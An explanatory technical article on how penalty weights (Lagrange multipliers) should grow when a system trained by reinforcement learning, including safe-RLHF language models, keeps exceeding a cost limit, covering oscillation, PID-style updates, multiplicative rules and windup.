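# How fast penalties should grow when an AI system keeps breaking a rule

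## What a growing penalty is and how its growth is measured

A growing penalty is one that developers raise for as long as an AI system keeps breaking a rule. Developers train such a system by scoring what it does and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. To enforce the rule, they subtract the penalty from the score when the system breaks the rule. If the penalty grows too slowly, the system keeps breaking the rule through much of its training. If it grows too fast, the system may become too cautious to be useful, or alternate between breaking the rule and being too cautious.

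A language model trained only to be helpful can learn to give harmful answers, because some of the answers users would find most helpful are harmful, such as working instructions for a crime. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), human checkers flagged as harmful 53.08% of one small model's answers to a set of test questions, many of which were meant to provoke harm. A model that refused every question would give no harmful answers, but nobody would use it. Developers therefore want a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm under a limit.

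Suppose they give every answer a reward for helpfulness and a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (plainly harmful). The average harm score over many answers is the *cost*. The highest average they will accept, say 0.10, is the *cost limit*, and the *violation* is the cost minus the limit. A model with a cost of 0.50 has a violation of 0.40. A model with a cost of 0.04 has a violation of −0.06, which means it has room to spare. Training then maximises a single number:

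reward − λ × violation

Here λ (lambda) is the *penalty weight*, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective for language models in this form, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a harm score of 1, while refusing the same question has a reward of 1.5 and a harm score of 0. The limit on harm affects both equally, so it drops out of the comparison. At a penalty weight of λ = 2, the harmful answer scores 4 − 2 = 2 and still beats the refusal. At λ = 3 it scores 1 and loses, with the switch at λ = 2.5. Now take a useful answer to a medical question, with a reward of 3 and a slight harm score of 0.2. A refusal with a reward of 1.5 beats it only once λ passes 7.5. A λ between 2.5 and 7.5 therefore removes the harmful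 answer and keeps the useful one, while a higher λ removes both.

### The basic update

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the usual method adjusts it during training. After each round the developers measure the cost and apply

λ_new = max(0, λ + growth rate × violation)

The "max" keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the model for doing harm. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that engineers call this way of updating λ integral control, because λ is in effect a running total of past violations.

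Three steps with invented figures show how it behaves. The cost limit is 0.10, the growth rate is 5 and λ starts at 0.

| Step | Cost | Violation | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.3 | 2.7 |

In the second step, λ still rises even though the cost has already fallen a long way, because the update depends on whether the cost is above the limit, not on whether it is rising or falling. In the third step, the model is well inside the limit, but λ barely falls.

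That slow descent follows from the arithmetic. An average harm score cannot fall below 0, so with a limit of 0.10 the violation can never be lower than −0.10, and λ can lose at most 0.5 in a step. It can gain as much as 4.5. The stricter the limit, the more lopsided this gets, and with a limit of exactly zero λ could never fall at all. (Some designs avoid the problem by using a cost that can go negative. Dai and colleagues do this: in their system a clearly harmless answer scores below zero.)

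### Additive and multiplicative growth

The basic update is additive, meaning each violation adds an amount to the penalty. The alternative is multiplicative growth, in which each violation multiplies the penalty by a factor. A penalty that starts at 1 reaches 11 after ten violations if each adds 1, and 1,024 if each doubles it. After twenty violations, it reaches 21 or 1,048,576, respectively.

Adding 1 doubles a penalty of 1 but raises a penalty of 100 by only 1%, so additive growth slows relative to the penalty's size. Multiplicative growth adds little while the penalty is small and much more once it is large. It also cannot start from zero, since zero times anything is zero.

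*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) combines both laws in one algorithm. The algorithm learns to run the engine of a simulated hybrid vehicle so that the battery's charge is within a narrow band at the end of a 3,605-step trip. Each training update covers 48 trips. One penalty weight grows additively, in proportion to how far the trips miss the band on average. The algorithm multiplies a second weight by 1.01 when fewer than 99% of the trips end inside the band, and by 0.995 otherwise.

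Multiplying a penalty weight by 1.01 at each update makes it about 7 times larger after 200 updates, while multiplying by 1.03 makes it about 370 times larger. Rownak and colleagues tested both factors, and only 1.01 worked. With 1.03, the weight reached its ceiling too quickly and training became unstable. They ran the comparison with a single random seed, so it doesn't establish a general threshold, but it suggests that a difference in the second decimal place of the factor can matter.

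They also calculate that the multiplicative weight holds steady when a certain fraction of updates miss the target, and that this fraction depends only on the two factors. For factors of 1.01 and 0.995, it is about one third. If more updates miss than that, the weight climbs until it hits the ceiling, however small the misses are. A basic additive rule, by contrast, raises the weight more for a large miss than for a small one.

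Multiplicative rules can also take account of the size of the violation. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ by a step proportional to both the violation and λ. With a rate of 0.01 and a violation of 1, λ grows by about 1% when it is 1 and by about 10.5% when it is 10. This growth is steeper than repeated multiplication by a constant factor.

### Starting level, growth rate, cap and decay

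A growing penalty has four settings, and people often call a penalty "harsh" or "mild" without saying which setting they mean. The starting level is the value of λ before the first violation. The growth rate is how much λ rises for a given violation. The cap is the highest value λ may reach, and the decay rate is how fast λ falls once the violations stop.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), treats the starting level and the growth rate as separate numbers that the user must choose by hand. It warns that setting either too high may leave the system with little reward, and setting either too low may leave it breaking the rule. The starting level matters less if the penalty grows quickly. If the penalty doubles with each violation, starting at 0.001 instead of 1 means it reaches any given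 level about ten violations later.

A cap can make the growth rate irrelevant. In the hybrid-vehicle experiments, the additive weight stayed close to its cap of 350 throughout training, so the cap determined the penalty's size for most of the run. Changing the cap had large effects. Over the last fifth of training, 39.8% of trips ended in the band with the weight at 100, 79.7% at 350, and 49.2% at 1,000. These results also come from one seed. Caps are more commonly set as a precaution. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a growth rate of 0.001 and a cap of 100 to prevent unbounded growth. A cap also limits windup, the build-up of a penalty while raising it has no effect.

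A penalty weight needs a separate rule for decay when the measured violation cannot be negative. Rownak and colleagues count a trip inside the band as a violation of zero, so their additive weight would never fall by itself. They therefore shrink it by a fixed fraction after any update in which all 48 trips succeed. This happened occasionally in one of their four training runs and never in the other three, so in those three the weight never fell.

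Growth rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the rewards and on the optimiser. Stooke and colleagues show that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but λ has to be ten times larger to balance the rewards, and the growth rate has to be ten times larger for λ to get there in the same time. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) lists a starting level of 0.001 and a rate of 0.035 for several of its methods, but it pairs them with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the signal. Under a steady violation, λ then moves by roughly 0.035 per update regardless of the violation's size.

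A fairer measure is how many updates λ takes, under a typical violation, to reach the level where behaviour changes. In the invented example, that level was 2.5 for the harmful answer. With a steady violation of 0.40, λ reaches it in two updates at a growth rate of 5 and in thirteen at a growth rate of 0.5.

### Overshoot and over-enforcement

"Overshoot" can be read in two opposite ways. Stooke and colleagues use it for cost that rises above the limit before the penalty brings it back. This is *cost overshoot*, and it means the system is breaking the rule. A reader who thinks of the penalty as a correction could easily take the word to mean that the correction went too far and pushed the cost well below the limit, at the expense of useful performance. *Over-enforcement* is a safer name for that fault. In the table above, the first two steps show cost overshoot. The third shows over-enforcement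 if the model got its cost down to 0.04 by refusing questions it could have answered acceptably. A cost that low is not a fault if the model remained as helpful as before.

"Overshooting" can also mean that λ itself climbs past the value where it finally settles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests for this in a simulation of a firm that maximises profit under a limit on its carbon emissions. λ barely overshoots, peaking at 1.405 and settling at about 1.40, but that is about 17% above the theoretically correct price of 1.20. A penalty weight can therefore settle too high without overshooting in this sense, and a weight that is too high pushes towards over-enforcement.

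Some measures can miss one of the two faults. Stooke and colleagues add up how far the system exceeds the limit over the course of training, which captures overshoot. A system that did nothing risky and nothing useful would score perfectly on that measure, so they plot the sum against the system's final reward, which over-enforcement would lower.

### Training weights and announced sanctions

The penalty discussed so far is a weight in a training objective, which is different in kind from a fine or a prison term. During training, the model produces answers, the training program scores them with the current λ, and an update to the parameters makes the low-scoring answers less likely. This works even if the model has no information about λ and does not expect or fear a penalty.

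An *announced sanction* changes behavior because people expect it. If drivers know that a third speeding fine will be ten times the first, some will slow down before they have paid any fine. Drivers who don't know the schedule can't respond to how steep it is. In training, a future penalty has no such early effect. If λ is 0 at the first update, that update puts no pressure on harmful answers, even if λ is certain to reach 100 later.

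A study of offenders who know the penalty schedule measures, at least in part, how they respond to penalties they have not yet received, and the basic training update has no equivalent. People also learn from fines they have already paid, which is closer to training, but even then they largely learn what the next offence will cost. Evidence about people therefore becomes relevant to an AI system when the system has information about the schedule and its behaviour depends on that information. That could happen during training, if a model has learned how its training works, but it is easiest to picture after deployment.

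A training weight usually has no effect after deployment, because the model's parameters no longer change. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, notes that an AI agent built on such a frozen model can solve a hard problem today and still have to start from scratch when it comes up tomorrow. Tablan proposes storing lessons as written rules in an external memory, which changes what the model reads but not its parameters. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval between a provider's updates at weeks to months. One exception is the coding model described in Cursor's *real time rl for composer*, which the company retrains on live use, with a new version every five hours. Even there, the penalty for a violation today affects only the next version.

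The growth rate can still affect a frozen model, because it influences which behaviour gets frozen. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that when λ and the model's behaviour keep moving, the system may satisfy the rule on average over time without satisfying it at any given moment. Developers therefore cannot stop training at an arbitrary step and assume that the result is close to the best one. If behaviour is swinging, they may save the model during a period of violations or over-enforcement.

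A penalty can keep running after deployment, but it has to act on the choice of output. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for language models by leaving the base model frozen and trading off reward against cost when the model generates an answer. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for simulated robots and a grid world. Their program multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λ × predicted cost) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and their predicted costs are 1 and 0, the probability of the costly one drops from 50% to about 27% at λ = 1 and to about 5% at λ = 3. After each episode, the basic update adjusts λ, with a cap. Compared with the same kind of model without this weighting, the method lowered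 the average cost in all five tasks tested and the final reward in four. It does not guarantee that the system will stay within the limit, partly because the program predicts only the cost of the next step.

Kwon and colleagues also give their model something close to an announced limit by telling it at every step how much more cost it may incur. The model's parameters are frozen, so it responds to that number as it learned to in training. If every training example starts from the same budget, the model has no examples of how to change its behaviour when the starting budget is small. When the researchers varied the budget across the examples, the model earned more reward at lower cost in two of the five tasks.

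## What mathematical models predict about overshoot and oscillation

Under the basic update, λ is a running total of past violations, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit. The cost therefore keeps falling and the system over-enforces the rule before λ starts to come down. If λ falls too far, the cost climbs back over the limit and the cycle repeats. Control engineers know this pattern from badly tuned integral controllers. Stooke and colleagues recognised it in their training curves because λ ran a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

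### Learner and penalty as a damped oscillator

A small model shows how large the swings get. Let x be the learner's average cost and d the cost limit. With no penalty, training for reward would bring the cost to some level x0, and a is the strength of that pull. Writing a prime for a rate of change, the model is

x' = −a(x − x0) − λ

λ' = α(x − d)

The first line describes the learner: reward pulls the cost towards x0 while the penalty pushes it down. The second line is the basic update in continuous time, with α as the growth rate. Now write e for the violation, x − d. Differentiating the first line and replacing λ' with αe gives a single equation:

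e'' + a e' + α e = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring moving through a thick liquid. The growth rate α corresponds to the stiffness of the spring, and a to the thickness of the liquid. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general version for a learner with many parameters, where a becomes a matrix built from the curvature of the objective and of the constraint. They also used an energy argument to show when the oscillations die out. In the small model, the energy is ½(e')² + ½αe². It changes at a rate of −a(e')², so it falls whenever e is changing, as long as a is positive. All of this damping comes from the learner and none from the basic penalty update.

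The cost oscillates around the limit if the *damping ratio*, a/(2√α), is below 1. Otherwise, the violation shrinks to zero without changing sign. Quadrupling the growth rate α halves the ratio.

In this example, a = 1, the limit is 1 and the unpenalised cost x0 is 2. The learner starts at a cost of 2 with λ = 0, so the initial violation is 1. The λ that would hold the cost at the limit is also 1. With λ held fixed, the learner closes about 63% of the gap to the cost where it would settle in one unit of time.

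At α = 0.25 the damping ratio is exactly 1 (critical damping). The cost falls to the limit without crossing it, but takes 7.8 time units to remove 90% of the violation. At α = 1 the cost reaches the limit after 2.4 units and then falls 0.16 below it, an over-enforcement of about 16% of the initial violation. At α = 4 the cost reaches the limit after 0.94 units, but the over-enforcement rises to about 44% and λ peaks at 2.25, more than twice the value needed to enforce the rule.

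The faster penalty does not settle sooner, either. At both α = 1 and α = 4, the swings shrink by about 39% per unit of time, because that rate depends only on a. Platt and Barr observed that as they strengthened the constraint, the swings became faster and convergence took longer. Part of the reason may be that a computer updates in steps. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, works through the same linear model one update at a time and finds that faster growth reduces the damping. If the cost responds one for one to the learner's parameter, the swings die out only when the growth rate per update is smaller than a.

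### A learner whose unpenalised cost keeps rising

Slow penalty growth looks safer when x0 is constant, but x0 rarely stays constant during training. As a system gets better at earning reward, the pressure towards breaking the rule can change. For example, a robot that has learned to run may hit more obstacles than one that can barely stand.

Suppose x0 drifts upward at a steady rate r. The equation becomes

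e'' + a e' + α e = a r

and the violation settles at a·r/α instead of zero. To keep the cost level, λ has to rise for as long as x0 does, at a rate of a·r. Under the basic update λ rises only while there is a violation, so a small violation has to persist to push it up. With r = 0.1, the lasting violation is 0.4 at α = 0.25, 0.1 at α = 1 and 0.025 at α = 4.

The central trade-off in plain accumulation is between over-enforcement and lasting violation. The growth rate that removes over-enforcement leaves the cost 0.4 above the limit for as long as the drift continues, while the faster rate that nearly removes the lasting violation, α = 4, causes a 44% swing at the start. That swing shrinks to about 2.5% after some seven time units, so which problem is worse depends partly on how long the drift lasts. In a long training run with steady drift, fast growth could easily be the better choice.

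The learner's starting point also matters. An untrained system may begin well inside the limit and cross it as it learns. If the cost in the example starts at 0 and climbs towards 2, it crosses the limit of 1 with λ still at zero. The cost overshoot then peaks at 0.74 for α = 0.25, 0.55 for α = 1 and 0.36 for α = 4. The over-enforcement that follows increases over the same values of α, from none to 0.09 to 0.16. At α = 100, however, both are below 0.1.

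In one sweep of growth rates, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillations shrink and eventually vanish as the rate increased, which seems to contradict the oscillator model. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle and conjectures that policy improvement drives the system at a frequency of its own, and that a fast enough penalty moves the system's natural frequency away from it. The case where the cost starts out climbing suggests a simpler explanation. When the cost crosses the limit at a given speed, a faster-growing penalty stops it closer to the limit, so the swings get smaller even though they are less damped. Nobody has tested either explanation on that sweep.

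Fast penalty growth works less well when drift goes up and down. Baelde's motivating case is an advertising system that has to spend a set budget each day while traffic rises and falls. A penalty weight that follows such a cycle has to swing somewhat, but at the worst frequency a fast-growing weight swings much further than it needs to. In the worked example, it swings roughly four times as far as necessary at α = 4, and this ratio increases in proportion to α.

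Another approach is to estimate the disturbances and cancel them directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the oscillations to a penalty that lags behind these disturbances, and adds an estimator that infers the total disturbance from the cost signal.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues escape most of the trade-off by letting the penalty respond to the present violation as well as the accumulated one. In the worked example, λ becomes the running total plus β times the current violation, and the oscillator becomes

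e'' + (a + β) e' + α e = a r

The proportional term β increases damping without changing the lasting violation, a·r/α. Developers can therefore choose α to handle drift and then choose β to prevent oscillation. Critical damping occurs at β = 2√α − a, which gives β = 3 when α = 4 and a = 1.

| Growth rate α | Proportional term β | Damping ratio | Over-enforcement | Lasting violation at drift 0.1 |
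|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | none | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 44% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5% or none | 0.025 |

The overshoot is "2.5% or none" because it depends on how the program handles the first update. If the program applies the proportional term immediately, λ jumps to 3 at the start, and the cost falls so quickly that it drops to 2.5% below the limit even at critical damping. If λ starts from 0 and the proportional term responds only to later changes, the cost never crosses the limit. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes both conventions and points out that choosing between them amounts to choosing the starting value of λ.

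A proportional term alone can't eliminate the violation. Without the running total, the penalty disappears as the violation does, so some violation has to remain to keep any penalty in place. With β = 3 and no accumulation, a quarter of the initial violation would remain permanently. This is the familiar weakness of a fixed penalty. *Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classifies classical penalty methods as proportional control and Lagrangian methods as integral control.

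The full rule, which Stooke and colleagues call PID after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, computes the penalty afresh at every update:

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × running total + K_D × rise in cost)

The three K's are gains that the developers choose. The running total cannot go below zero, and the last term counts only increases in cost since the previous update. If K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the basic update.

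The derivative term is the hardest to reason about. One might expect a penalty that reacts to the cost's rate of change to calm the swings, as a brake would. In the worked example it does the opposite. Adding γ times e' to the penalty gives

(1 + γ) e'' + a e' + α e = 0

The derivative term makes the weight on the spring heavier. Dividing by 1 + γ weakens both the damping and the spring, but the damping ratio still falls, to a/(2√(α(1 + γ))). At α = 4, a derivative term of γ = 1 would raise the over-enforcement from 44% to 57%. While the cost is falling, the derivative term is negative and reduces the penalty, which slows the fall at first. The violation then lasts longer, so λ accumulates more.

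The derivative term does help while the cost is rising, however, because it slows the rise. For the learner that starts inside the limit, setting γ = 1 activates the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. The cost then crosses the limit at half the speed, and at α = 4 the overshoot drops from 0.36 to 0.28. Stooke and colleagues keep this benefit and avoid most of the drawback by ignoring decreases in cost, but they warn that a derivative term may be prone to instability when the constraint is curved.

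*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that derivative feedback makes it harder for the learner to move in directions that change the cost. In the limit of an infinitely strong derivative term, the learner moves only in directions that leave the cost unchanged. In the one-variable example it would not move, but a network with millions of parameters still has plenty of ways to improve. The proofs use the derivative term only for rules of the form "keep the cost exactly at this value". For rules of the form "keep the cost at or below this value", the kind at issue here, they use only proportional and integral terms.

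### The νPI rule and the trouble with momentum

Measured costs are noisy, and a proportional term passes the noise straight into the penalty. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, propose a rule called νPI (ν is the Greek letter nu) that smooths the proportional part. After the first update, it changes λ by

α × violation + β(1 − ν) × (violation − running average of past violations)

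The setting ν, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the average reaches. At ν = 0, the average is just the previous violation, and the rule is ordinary proportional-integral control.

The second part of the formula compares the current violation with recent ones. Suppose the violation has been steady at 0.40. The table shows how much λ changes next under three rules: plain accumulation with α = 1, νPI with α = β = 1 and ν = 0, and accumulation with positive momentum of 0.3, scaled to match plain accumulation under a steady violation.

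| Next violation | Plain accumulation | νPI | Positive momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.47 |
| 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.19 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.05 |

Sohrabi and colleagues divide the behaviour of νPI into three modes. When the violation gets worse, or when the system comes back within the limit, νPI moves λ in the same direction as plain accumulation but faster (the first and last rows). When the violation is shrinking moderately, νPI still raises λ, but more slowly than plain accumulation. When the violation has shrunk a lot, νPI lowers λ even though the system is still breaking the rule. With these settings, the third mode begins when the violation falls below half its previous value, and a larger β makes it begin sooner. Plain accumulation would keep raising λ until the system reached the limit, which is why λ ends up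 too high.

Momentum is a standard technique for training neural networks. Each step includes a fraction of the previous step, so steps in a consistent direction build up speed. The last column of the table shows that momentum backfires when applied to λ, because λ then rises more when the violation is shrinking and less when it is growing. In the bottom row, λ still rises even though the system has stopped breaking the rule.

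Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum, including the popular Nesterov variant, is a special case of νPI in which the proportional gain β is negative. A negative β reduces damping, which explains the swings. At α = 4, a β of −0.5 halves the damping ratio, and at β = −1 the swings in the worked example would never die out. *Negative* momentum, which subtracts a fraction of the previous step, corresponds to a positive β and therefore adds damping.

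### Multiplicative growth

Every rule so far has been additive. The simplest multiplicative rule replaces the second line of the model with λ' = αλe, so that a given violation raises λ by a given percentage. The same substitution as before yields

e'' + a e' + (αλ) e = 0

The spring's stiffness is now αλ, so the effective growth rate rises and falls with the penalty λ. While λ is small, the spring is weak and little happens. As λ grows, the spring stiffens and the damping ratio, now a/(2√(αλ)), falls.

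In a numerical solution of the worked example with α = 1 and a starting penalty of 0.01, the cost falls slowly at first, covering less than a quarter of the distance to the limit in the first four time units. It reaches the limit at about 6.6 units, compared with 2.4 under the additive rule with the same α. Over-enforcement is around 11%, less than the additive rule's 16%, because λ stays below 1 during the approach and the restoring force is therefore weaker.

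In this example the multiplicative rule needs a λ of only 1. If it needed a λ of 4, because reward pulled the cost four times as far above the limit, the damping ratio near the final state would be 0.25 for the same α. If it needed a λ of 0.25, the ratio would be 1. An additive rule with α = 1 would have a ratio of 0.5 in every case. A multiplicative rule tuned on an easy task, where a light penalty is enough, may therefore oscillate on a task with a stronger incentive to exceed the limit.

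Upward drift makes this happen gradually within a single run. The lasting violation under multiplicative growth is a·r/(αλ), which shrinks as λ rises. The system therefore follows the limit more closely while its damping steadily worsens, and swings could appear late in a run that had looked stable. The rule that Dai and colleagues apply to language models, in which the percentage increase is proportional to λ, should be even more sensitive. Its effective growth rate rises with the square of the penalty, so quadrupling λ makes the spring sixteen times stiffer.

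Multiplicative rules also respond slowly when violations return after a quiet period. With α = 1, ten time units at a cost 0.5 below the limit shrink λ to less than 1% of its earlier value. When violations resume, λ grows slowly at first because its growth is proportional to its current value. An additive penalty might have fallen to zero in the meantime, but it starts rising at its full rate with the first new violation.

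### Why convergence proofs want a slow penalty

Many mathematical proofs that this kind of training works assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy, the part of the system that chooses its actions. Researchers call this the two-timescale condition. When λ is nearly constant, the policy trains against a nearly fixed objective and has time to get close to the best behaviour for that λ. The violation measured then correctly indicates whether λ is too low or too high. When λ changes quickly, the measurement comes from a policy that has only partly adapted to the last change, so λ is adjusted in response to a violation that may already be shrinking.

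In the worked example, too, when α is far below 0.25, the cost falls as λ rises smoothly to its final value, but the system breaks the rule for a long time. Because λ is α times the running total of violations, the net violation over the whole run must equal the final λ divided by α. With a final λ of 1, that is 0.25 at α = 4, 4 at α = 0.25 and 20 at α = 0.05. Stooke and colleagues make the same criticism of the proofs, which allow a great many rule-breaking policies before the penalty takes full effect.

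Actual software does the reverse. Baelde found that the default step size for the penalty in three widely used code libraries was between 117 and 167 times the step size for the policy. This ratio corresponds to α in the worked example, where a value of 117 would give a damping ratio of about 0.05 and over-enforcement of more than 85%. Those figures are unlikely to hold exactly in practice, because a real network's values of a are unknown and the common optimisers rescale each step. But the proofs people cite for these methods cover a different regime from the one used in practice.

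The penalty doesn't have to change slowly, at least in well-behaved problems. Baelde notes that the underlying theorem requires only that one of the two processes be much slower than the other, and later authors chose λ as the slow one. The continuous model converges for any positive α. Centorrino and colleagues prove fast convergence without a slow λ when the rule is linear and the objective is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The two-timescale condition is a way to prove convergence in harder settings, where the objective is irregular and the measurements are noisy.

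### What delay, noise and non-convexity take away

Delay is the strongest argument against fast penalty growth. Suppose each update of λ uses a cost measured some time earlier. At α = 0.25, the worked example still settles with delays up to about 5.5 time units. The limit falls to 1.15 units at α = 1 and 0.26 at α = 4. With longer delays, the swings grow. Adding the proportional term β = 3 at α = 4 raises the limit to 0.48, which is still far below the limit at α = 0.25.

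Averaging is a common source of delay, because a program that averages the cost over recent steps is partly reacting to old behaviour. In a small test agent, Baelde calculates that averaging over ten steps cut the damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034. But averaging is also the usual remedy for noise. With β = 3, a measurement error of 0.1 in the cost immediately moves λ by 0.3, and a derivative term amplifies quick fluctuations even more. Sohrabi and colleagues found the unsmoothed proportional term unstable on one noisy task, which is why their rule includes ν. More smoothing reduces noise but adds delay, and developers can't use the models to find the best compromise without knowing the size of both.

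A subtler lag can arise because the policy usually learns from an *estimate* of how its behaviour affects the cost, while the λ update uses the measured cost directly. Baelde shows that if the cost's sensitivity to behaviour varies regularly, and the variation affects only one of the two updates, the system's oscillations can keep growing, as a child on a swing goes higher by shifting weight at the right moments. This happens when the sensitivity varies at about twice the system's natural frequency and the mismatch exceeds four times the damping ratio. That threshold is a 100% variation at α = 4 but only about 20% at α = 100. Baelde's remedy is to use the same estimate in both updates. The linear theory is only a rough guide here, since it wrongly predicted that a proportional term would fail to stop these oscillations in the test agent.

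Non-convexity can undermine the models' basic assumption that the damping a is positive. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective, and a non-convex objective, such as a neural network's, has an irregular shape with several valleys and ridges, so a may be zero or negative. Whatever the growth rate α, the worked example oscillates forever if a is zero, and its swings grow if a is negative, which happens when each further bit of rule-breaking brings more benefit than the last.

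Platt and Barr saw undamped oscillation when they applied their method to a signal-decoding problem, because the objective was linear and so had no curvature. Adding a conventional penalty on the square of the violation stopped the oscillation, and any penalty strength between 0.02 and 2.0 worked.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the proportional term is closely related to that cure. When the rule is an exact equality, training with a proportional-integral penalty takes the policy through the same sequence of steps as training with an added squared penalty. For rules with an upper limit, the two methods can reach the same set of solutions by different paths. The squared penalty adds the missing curvature, so with a large enough β, training can settle on some solutions that plain accumulation never can. In the worked example with a = −1, any β above 1 makes the damping positive again.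 However, a very large β slows learning because it makes the training problem steep in some directions and flat in others. The equivalence also holds only if the policy takes a single ordinary gradient step for each update of λ. For programs that take several, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the squared penalty explicitly.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example with no curvature in which the standard updates spiral outward. With a step size of 0.1, each update increases the distance from the solution by about 0.5%, or 64% after a hundred updates. The average over all the updates may still be close to the solution, but developers release only the last version. Li and colleagues add a prediction step to the updates of both the model and λ, and prove that the last version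 then converges. The full guarantee assumes a model that can represent any distribution of answers. For a real network, they prove only that the last version gets near the best solution, within a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

The models also assume that a larger penalty always lowers the cost. Zhang and colleagues prove this only for strongly convex reward and cost objectives. With a neural network, generally neither objective is strongly convex, and if the cost stops responding to the penalty, λ keeps climbing. Finally, nearly all of this analysis concerns a single rule. When training has to satisfy several limits at once, each penalty changes the behaviour that the others respond to. In one such task, *LOCU* (2026) reports that a PID penalty followed the limits reasonably steadily only within a narrow range of integral gains, around 0.001.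 The tolerance for different growth rates that Stooke and colleagues found with one rule may therefore not carry over to several.

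## What control engineering shows about penalties that build up too far

Windup, in which a penalty keeps growing while raising it has no effect, is an old problem in control engineering. Most industrial controllers contain a running total like the one used to set λ, and developers can apply several of the engineers' remedies to a penalty weight.

### Windup in a heater and a car

A heater's controller might set the power from a running total of how far the room has been below its target temperature. On a cold day with a window open, the heater reaches full power and the room is still too cold. The heater is now saturated, but the running total keeps rising while the room is cold, and might reach the equivalent of 300% power. When somebody closes the window, the room warms past the target. The total falls only while the room is too warm, so the heater stays at full power until the total has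 dropped from 300% to 100%.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate the same thing with a car's cruise control. Five seconds in, the car meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully, which gives the engine only slightly more force than it needs. The car regains its set speed at 25 seconds. By then the running total is so large that the throttle stays fully open, and the car goes well over the set speed before settling at 40 seconds. While the throttle is stuck fully open, the measured speed has no effect on it, so the controller can't correct the car's speed.

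Windup lasts longer when the target is out of reach. In *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) show a controller accumulating error for as long as its target is impossible to reach. When they replace the target with a reachable one, the system takes a long time to respond because the accumulated error has to fall first.

### How a penalty weight saturates

λ has no maximum unless developers set one, but its effect on behaviour can still run out. The simplest case is a system that cannot obey the rule yet. A robot that hasn't learned to steer will hit obstacles whether λ is 1 or 100, and raising λ does little until it has learned. If the cost limit is lower than any cost the system could ever reach, λ rises for the rest of training.

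Saturation can also come from the training program. A large λ can cause destabilising changes to the parameters, so Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. This gives the reward a weight of 1/(1+λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1+λ). The division doesn't change which behaviour is best for a given λ, but it limits how hard one update can push the cost down. When λ rises from 9 to 99, the cost's weight rises only from 90% to 99%, while the reward's weight falls from 10% to 1%. The system therefore gains little in compliance and nearly stops learning to be useful. Stooke and colleagues point out that developers could adjust the share λ/(1+λ) directly, which has a natural maximum of 1, but they did not test this.

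λ has a floor as well, at zero. Casti, Bastianello and colleagues (2023), in *A Control Theoretical Approach to Online Constrained Optimization*, and Centorrino and colleagues both treat this floor as a form of saturation. Suppose a system stays 0.5 below its limit for 100 updates, at a growth rate of 0.05. Without a floor on the running total, it would sink to −2.5. If the system then broke the rule by 0.5, λ would stay at zero for another 100 updates while the total climbed back. The "max" in the basic update prevents this.

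A wound-up λ is worse than a wound-up heater in one respect. The heater can't run above 100%, however large its running total, but a λ that is five times too large acts at full strength as soon as the system can respond.

### How long a wound-up penalty lasts

Suppose a system exceeds its limit by 2 for 50 updates because it cannot yet obey the rule. At a growth rate of 0.05, λ rises by 0.1 per update, from 0 to 5. The system then learns how to comply, and a λ of 1 would be enough to keep it compliant. But because λ is still 5, the system overcorrects and stays 0.5 below its limit. λ now falls by only 0.025 per update, so it takes 160 updates to return to 1. If λ had been capped at 2, it would have taken 40.

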